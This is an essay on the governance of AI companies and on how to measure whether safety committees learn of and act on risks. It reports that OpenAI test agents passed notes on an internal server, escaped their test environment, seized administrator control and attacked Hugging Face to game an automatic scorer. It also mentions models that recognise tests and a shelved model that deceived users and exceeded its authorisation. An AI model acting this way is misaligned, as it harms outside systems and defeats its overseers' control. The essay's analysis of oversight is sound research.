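Guo and Wang's results suggest that directors respond to the people who choose them. This is the finding most likely to carry over to AI companies, since it is hard to see why directors there would behave differently. It is a reason to let people who care about outsiders choose the directors.

The difficulty is that the people who choose the directors are not chosen by anyone else. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Critics usually expect them to do too little because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter warn that they may also do too much and harm both the investors and their own mission.

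Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would stop selling through its Israeli licensee. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. Unilever then gave the licensee what he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, against the directors' wishes.

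Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed while Murati, Sutskever and most of the directors who had removed him left. But in both cases the directors lost because someone else controlled something essential. Unilever controlled the ice cream business's operations, and OpenAI could not function without its staff. The directors may have provoked more conflict than was wise, but they also had less power than their legal documents suggested. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes that the paper discusses.)

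*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), published in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains why the staff were so powerful. Employees and Microsoft mattered more in the crisis than traditional shareholders because they owned equity and also supplied things that OpenAI could not easily replace. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would effectively stop without Microsoft's servers. Employees were about to sell shares, and outside investors were pulling out of the deal. A sale that went ahead in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

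The argument that profit motivated the staff is partly speculation, as the article acknowledges. They may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry that nobody had explained the decision. Whatever their motives, studies that look only at who elects the directors would miss the people who reversed the decision.

Anthropic and OpenAI handle the missing principal differently. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the trustees, which protects investors if the trustees overreach but makes the trustees more likely to do too little. *Amoral Drift* points out that stockholders can also sue the trustees, but would be unlikely to sue them for allowing something profitable and unsafe. OpenAI's 2025 charter requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, on safety and security matters. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can apparently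 intervene if the foundation appoints or keeps directors who act against the mission. Because the attorneys general answer to the public, OpenAI's directors have something closer to a principal outside the company, provided that the attorneys general learn what the directors are doing.

### What managers tell the directors

The finding that directors depend on managers for information carries over almost unchanged to AI companies. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who now works for one of Musk's companies, testified that the board expressed extreme concern that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Even directors with the formal power to stop a release cannot use it if they learn of the product only after customers have it.

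AI may make it even harder for boards to learn about dangers. An inspector can measure how far a tank has corroded, but the measurement still has to reach the board. Anthropic's draft prospectus admitted that some of its models can recognise when they are being tested, so the company's managers may not know how dangerous a model is. Directors can penalise managers for hiding bad news, but this does not help if the managers don't know about the danger.

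Directors also have to persuade others. A board that dismisses a chief executive after two years of losses can point to losses everyone can see, but OpenAI's directors had only private evidence about Altman's honesty when they dismissed him. Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things, yet she wanted him to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification. A board that acts early on a safety risk will have the same difficulty, because the harm that would prove it right has not happened.

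### Independence and knowledge of the business

The loss of knowledge that Bowen and Taillard describe would probably hurt a safety committee more than an ordinary board, because someone on the committee has to judge whether a test of a model is meaningful.

According to Board Agenda, Tallarita (2023) argues in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that directors should have "cognitive distance" from developers, meaning that they should see the risks differently. The board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of this distance because several of its members were AI experts, and Tallarita suspects that the business people who replaced them also had too little. He also wants directors to put in more time and disagree more openly than directors at conventional companies do.

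After the Texas City refinery explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP for a director who understood process safety, while Tallarita asks for people who do not think like the engineers. A committee can include both, but the evidence does not show how many of each it needs, because Bowen and Taillard measured lost profits rather than missed hazards, and Tallarita reasons mostly from one board. Research linking friendly boards to share price crashes gives some support to his worry about groupthink, but it does not show that outsiders to AI would judge its dangers better.

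### Where a finding might reverse

Directors who serve shareholders more faithfully make an AI company more cautious only if its shareholders want more caution than its managers do. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors wanted to bring back a chief executive whose haste had reportedly worried some directors. Later SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, apparently made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on profits. Directors who represented such investors more faithfully would probably have pushed for faster releases.

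Competition could also have the opposite effect at AI companies. Guo and Wang think that it restrains careless managers, which leaves directors less to correct. Careless manufacturers do lose ground, because injured workers raise their costs. But an AI company that spends three months on extra tests loses ground to one that does not, at least until something goes wrong. Strong competition would then leave directors with more neglect to correct, and correcting it would put the company at a greater disadvantage.

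A rule that added shareholder-elected independent directors to every AI company might therefore slow some of them down and speed others up. The average effect across the industry could be near zero even if the rule had large effects on each company.

### How far one dismissal can be generalised

The case does show that a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive can give it little power in practice when the staff can leave together and a rich partner is ready to hire them. This is true whatever the directors' motives were.

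Much else about the firing was specific to OpenAI. The board gave staff only a brief explanation, employees were waiting to sell shares, and Microsoft had enough computers for a whole research team to resume work. The directors might have won if they had explained themselves more fully, or if no competitor could have hired 700 people. They also used their most drastic power by firing the chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee can now halt the release of a model, which would give employees much less reason to resign.

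Failures of this kind are also easier to see than successes. If a board has quietly persuaded a chief executive to delay a dangerous model, outsiders may never hear about it. Fried and Reiter stress that the only two companies whose investors could not remove such directors, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, both had public breakdowns. But the companies had spent a combined total of about 32 years under these arrangements by the time Fried and Reiter wrote. Two breakdowns in that time are consistent with a yearly chance of breakdown anywhere from about 1 to 23 per cent. That range matters to investors but does not measure the danger to anyone else.

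Older research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, does not fill the gap. *Amoral Drift* cites findings that such companies are relatively profitable, and that they do better when the foundation's directors identify with their role as owners. It doubts that Anthropic's trustees will do so, because they serve one-year terms. But profit tells us little about whether a foundation would stop a dangerous release. Fried and Reiter add that the foundations that own companies such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk have missions that rarely conflict with investors' interests. Those foundations have seldom faced the choice that an AI company's trustees exist to make, so the research cannot show whether short terms would weaken those trustees.

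### Company boards or public control

Tallarita concludes that governments, not boards, have to control catastrophic risk. Matteo Gatti sets out the reasoning in a review for Jotwell. A company can bind itself to pursue safety over profit, but a competitor without that restriction can hire away its people and use their knowledge. Investors will also prefer companies that leave more room for profit, so more careful companies will struggle to raise money. Finally, corporate governance works by giving somebody the right to decide what happens when something unforeseen occurs, and that right is useless if nobody can switch the AI system off. Tallarita wants legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards, although he thinks good governance can help in the meantime.

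OpenAI's staff nearly proved his point about hiring. His argument about uncontrollable systems is less decisive, because it concerns what a board can do after control is lost, and a board might prevent that loss by stopping an earlier release. Governments also have to find out what is happening inside a company, which is harder for them than for its directors.

People who think well-designed boards can reduce risk rely on this kind of early intervention. The decision to release a model comes when someone can still prevent the harm. An ethics board that reviews releases could add a check if it has the right expertise, enough staff and money, and the power to bind the company. Purely advisory bodies have a poor record. In 2019 Google closed an outside council on AI a week after announcing it. In 2022 nine of the 11 active members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after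 the company announced, over their objections, plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. These failures are consistent with the view that design matters, but they are not evidence that a better design would succeed.

The best-known example of a body whose decisions do bind a company is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review what it allows on its platforms. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue that the board's principles would work for AI. They want overseers to have guaranteed funding, fixed terms and control over their own membership. They also want standards that the company cannot change for its convenience, and published reasons for each decision. They criticise Anthropic's trust on these grounds, whose governing agreement was not public when they wrote in July 2026.

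Meta's Oversight Board reports more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations, of which it counts about 75 per cent as adopted in whole or part. This is a better record than most companies' advisory bodies have. But the binding decisions concern whether particular posts stay up. Meta can comply at little cost, someone can complain about each post, and a mistake can usually be put right. A decision to withhold a new model might cost billions of dollars, and the people it protected would never know. Meta's settlement over children's safety came after years of this oversight, which suggests that a company can obey a body that judges individual posts and still cause great harm through the rest of its business. The case for published reasons and secure funding does not depend on the Board's record and seems sound.

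Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee even though he believes the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thinks a single developer can do a lot by improving its safeguards, slowing down if necessary and sharing evidence about risk. Reaching an acceptable level would also require coordination within and between countries, so he and Tallarita agree that boards are not enough. They disagree more about how much a board can do before governments act.

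Christiano asks the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own committee should meet the same standard. A year without a catastrophe would not show that the committee had met it, because such a year is very likely even by his estimate of the risk.

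## What could be measured at AI companies instead?

AI catastrophes happen too rarely for outsiders to judge a safety committee's results by them, but smaller failures happen often enough to check. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, had got out of test environments. The failure with the fullest public record happened at OpenAI, whose safety committee already had the power to halt releases.

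### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computer systems, with some safeguards switched off and no direct internet access. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the unauthorised internet use.

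On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents using the server as a message board and a route through the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July, and the next day staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

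Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the next day that the company was connected to the attack, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

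The Safety and Security Committee first appears in that day's announcement, in which OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions in its research systems. A week later the company promised to review its findings with the committee after finishing its investigation. Its account of the initial response does not date the first briefing or record any decision by the committee. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July. The committee may have insisted on these steps or heard about them afterwards.

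### Counting incidents and near misses

The alert of 27 June was a precursor event, since the agents were already using the route that they later used to get out. A count of such events would show how often agents get past a company's controls. Several totals exist, but they measure different things:

- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.
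- OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November.
- OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to MK's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), which cites *The Guardian*.
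- Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

A fair comparison of the 80 and four incidents would need a shared definition of an incident and a measure of exposure, such as the hours that agents spend with access to tools. The companies may define an incident differently, and one may run far more agents than the other, so the counts alone do not show that Anthropic is twenty times safer. With invented figures, 80 incidents in 40 million agent-hours is two per million, while four incidents in one million agent-hours is four per million.

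As with recorded violations at other companies, the number of incidents found also depends on how hard anyone looks. OpenAI's automated monitoring of models' written reasoning used to concentrate on coding work. Since July the company has extended it to training and testing, so it should now find more incidents. Telling whether an increase reflects better detection or greater danger requires an estimate of how many incidents the company misses.

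Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish, and their solution is to catch some twice. Suppose the company finds 40 incidents in a year. Outsiders, working separately, find 10, and five of those are already on the company's list. The company seems to catch about half of what happens, so the total is roughly

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times 10}{5}=80$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two counts and $m$ is the overlap. This assumes that the company is no likelier to find an incident that outsiders also find. In practice, a noisy attack is easier for everyone to notice, so the true total is probably higher than 80.

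The method needs the company's private list of incidents, because the company may know about incidents it has not published. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders had reported them. But it had known that its agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose the hijacking. When the company published six reports of misbehaviour in September, it warned that they did not show how often misbehaviour happens.

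Near misses also need a score for how close they came to causing harm. Nuclear engineers can calculate one from a model of the reactor, but nobody has an equivalent model of how an AI company could lose control. A cruder score would count the controls that still stood between the agents and harm to outsiders. It should treat two controls that depend on the same server as one. OpenAI's agents, for example, took over a server and used it both as a message board and as their way out.

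### How far bad news travels

The next measure is the share of serious incidents that reach an independent director, and how long they take to get there. The delay depends on the starting point. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers one day after the alert of 19 July, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and about eight weeks after a team first saw agents on the internet. An outsider should therefore count from the earliest record in any of the company's systems, even if nobody understood it at the time.

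OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But its plan for handling incidents sets no deadline for telling the committee.

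The company's September disclosure policy has a similar gap. Researchers report misbehaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The safety and alignment department also decides what to publish, according to Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment as models bypass safeguards*. Neither article mentions a role for the committee.

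Less is known about Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, like Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, disclosed incidents months after they happened. Neither The Indian Express nor Infosecurity Magazine reports when Anthropic's directors or trustees heard about the four cases, or what they decided.

A company could test whether news of a serious incident reaches its directors before a real one happens. In a staged drill, an outsider plants evidence of an incident, such as a false log of an agent reaching the internet, and tells only the committee's chair about the drill. The outsider then records whether the news reaches the other directors, how long it takes, and whether the report they get still conveys how serious the incident is. In such a drill, the alert of 27 June would have counted as a failure at the first step, because the staff on call decided that the test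 could continue.

Drills would have to be frequent to show much. If news gets through in 12 drills out of 12, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is still 22 per cent. If it gets through in 60 out of 60, the limit is 5 per cent. Drills should also test whether staff can stop the agents. David Robinson, who led safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, has described an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* in Tom's Hardware.

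The success rate in drills will probably overstate how often real warnings reach the directors, because a planted incident has to be recognisable as serious, while real warnings are often ambiguous, as the one in June was. Drills do have one advantage over the other measures, because the outsider knows in advance exactly what the directors should hear.

### Whether repairs last

A committee's job under the White House Accord is to see that problems get fixed, so the most direct measure of whether it is doing that job is time to repair. The auditor lists the problems and the company records the repairs, so each can check the other's records.

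By this measure OpenAI did well in early July. It took the compromised server offline the day staff found the problem and blocked the weakness by the next day. But on 8 July agents found a new way to pass notes through the rebuilt server, and by 9 July one had used a different weakness in the same software to reach the internet. On 19 July agents running another model regained administrator control with a signing key that earlier agents had left in storage.

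An auditor should therefore count a problem as fixed only after trying again to exploit it and the weaknesses around it. A company's average repair time can also mislead if it leaves out problems that are still open. If a company fixes eight problems in five days each and leaves two open for 200 days, its average for finished repairs is still five days.

### Releases and training runs that companies stop

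On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persistent enough to finish difficult work, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* interview.

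This was a costly decision, announced the day before OpenAI's annual conference for developers. It is good evidence that the company sometimes puts safety first, but weak evidence about the committee, which neither account mentions. Once managers had decided against the release, the committee had nothing to veto, so there would be no vetoes to count whether it had made managers more cautious or had never looked at the model.

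The same problem arises with OpenAI's pauses in training. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company halted training of some of its most advanced models in September after further security concerns, but it does not attribute the pause or the shelved release to the committee.

A better approach would be to track each decision from the start, recording the test results, the internal Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the managers' decision and the committee's decision, with the date of each. Researchers could then count how often the committee changed the outcome. They could also see cases that came close to disagreement, such as a release that managers postponed after the committee asked a question.

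The record should include models that the company uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a committee could have reviewed every release carefully and never considered it.

### Thresholds kept or rewritten

Companies publish the levels of capability or danger at which they promise extra precautions, so anyone can see when they change the text. The number of changes means little, because frequent revisions like Anthropic's could reflect learning as well as loosening. It is more useful to apply the old and new versions to the same model. If the old version would have required extra precautions and the new one doesn't, the company has loosened its policy, and the dates show whether it did so before or after it saw the test results. Outsiders can read both versions but usually can't see the full test results.

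A company can also leave a threshold vague until it has to apply it. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the hijacking of the German wiki because the hijacking did not amount to a security incident. Only then did it set out to write criteria for such cases.

Even an unchanged threshold protects people only if someone checks whether it has been crossed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among senior staff in other teams (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). This may have made the work better or worse, but comparing policy texts would not reveal the change. Researchers should therefore also record how many people run the tests and how much time they have.

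### What experts expect

The remaining candidate is to ask people who know the systems how likely a catastrophe is. Public estimates are hard to compare. Christiano's were 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, which together imply that he expects the risk to rise:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{0.85}{0.96}}\approx 5.9\text{ per cent}$$

in each of the second and third years. MK reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, puts the chance that AI smarter than humans kills everyone at 50 per cent, and expects the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. The two men are describing different events over different periods, so an average of their figures would mean nothing.

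A structured exercise would ask participants how likely one defined event is within a set period. They would answer privately, exchange reasons, and then estimate again. Committee members, staff and outsiders should all take part, because a large gap between staff and directors would suggest that directors are missing something.

Nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk against a track record, but the people who make such estimates could also forecast events that come sooner, such as whether outsiders will reveal an undisclosed incident within six months. A forecast of 70 per cent for something that then happens gets a penalty of $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$, while a forecast of 50 per cent gets 0.25 whatever happens. These penalties help identify poor forecasters of incidents, though someone can forecast incidents well and be badly wrong about catastrophe.

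The estimates may be most useful for comparing choices. If a director estimates that two more months of testing would cut the risk of a release from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, colleagues can see the expected benefit of the delay and ask for the reasoning behind it. But a written estimate could later become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives directors a reason to write down a low number or none.

### When a measure becomes a target

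At the Texas City refinery, managers' bonus scores rose while the plant became more dangerous. If regulators, investors or journalists begin to judge AI companies by any of these measures, managers there will have similar reasons to improve the number in the easiest way.

| Measure | Who holds the records | How a company could improve the figure without reducing the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | The company; outsiders find some | Monitor less, or define an incident narrowly |
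| Share that reaches the committee, and speed | The company and the committee | Forward every alert, so that directors cannot find the serious ones |
| Time to repair | Auditors have the findings, the company has the repair logs | Fix exactly what the auditor reported and nothing near it |
| Releases delayed, changed or stopped | The company | Announce ambitious releases that it never expected to make |
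| Thresholds | The public has the texts, the company has the test results | Keep the threshold and make the test easier |
| Staged drills | Whoever runs them | Teach staff to recognise drills |
| Expert estimates | The people asked | Choose optimistic experts |

Pairing measures makes them harder to game. A company that monitors less will report fewer incidents, but it will also catch fewer planted ones. A company that forwards every alert to its directors will do well on speed, but badly when an outsider asks those directors which incident last month was the most serious.

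### Who controls the records

Most of the evidence in the table belongs to the company. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders see part of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity. They state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

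The visit changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

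But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the unauthorised internet use in May, the alert of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July, which are the events that bear on whether directors should have known sooner. The investigators also studied what the agents did, not what managers told the board.

OpenAI has since agreed to longer visits. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models, monitoring and training. OpenAI links this work to its promises under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of the assignments ITPro describes concerns the committee.

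The terms of access also limit what evaluators can publish. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses, a useful safeguard. A study of whether bad news reaches directors would rely heavily on what employees say, so the limit on publishing it would still hurt that study more than a study of models.

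State officials also say they have had trouble getting information. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had been transparent and had engaged constructively with the office, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

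### A study of the Accord's committees

The Accord creates an opportunity to study oversight because six companies have promised to set up similar committees. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, already have one, so researchers could date the change from when a committee starts receiving reports directly from the company's internal checkers and outside auditors, as the Accord envisages.

If the companies choose their own start dates, those with a recent scandal may go first, and they would probably improve anyway. Assigning the dates by lottery would avoid this. Suppose the study lasts two years, with no direct reporting in the first six months, and two companies begin at the start of each six-month period after that. Researchers can then compare companies that have begun with those still waiting, and each company with its own past. The signatories already plan to meet to develop standards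 and could agree on the lottery at those meetings.

If six companies start direct reporting in pairs, one pair at a time, a lottery can assign them to the three start dates in 90 ways. If direct reporting has no effect, the chance that the order drawn shows the largest improvement of all 90 is about 1 per cent, so six companies are just enough for a meaningful test. If two companies have already begun and only four can enter the lottery, there are six possible orders and the chance is 17 per cent. The study would therefore have to start before direct reporting begins at most of the companies.

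The researchers should publish their definitions and methods before the first drill. The main outcome could be the share of drills in which the news reaches an independent director within 48 hours. Secondary outcomes could include how long news of real incidents takes to reach directors, the share of repairs that pass a second test after 90 days, and the number of release decisions the committee changed. Scorers should not know which company they are scoring or whether it has begun.

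With one drill a month at each company, the study would have 72 drills under the old arrangements and 72 under the new. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent takes about 36 drills in each condition, and detecting a rise from 80 to 90 per cent takes about 196. If drills at the same company tend to succeed or fail together, more drills would be needed in both cases, and the study might fail to detect even quite large improvements.

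The researchers would need complete alert logs, committee papers and minutes, and the right to choose which incidents to examine. They would also need to be free to publish without the company's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. This is more than OpenAI has granted any outsider so far.

Even with that access, the study could not show whether independence matters, because all six committees would be independent. It also could not show that directors decide well once they have heard the news, and 12 company-years would provide almost no information about how often catastrophes happen. The signatories' meetings might spread good practice to companies still waiting their turn, which would make direct reporting look less effective than it is. Since nobody can compel a company to stay in the study, the organisers should agree at the outset to publish the name of any company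 that leaves, its departure date, and its results up to then.
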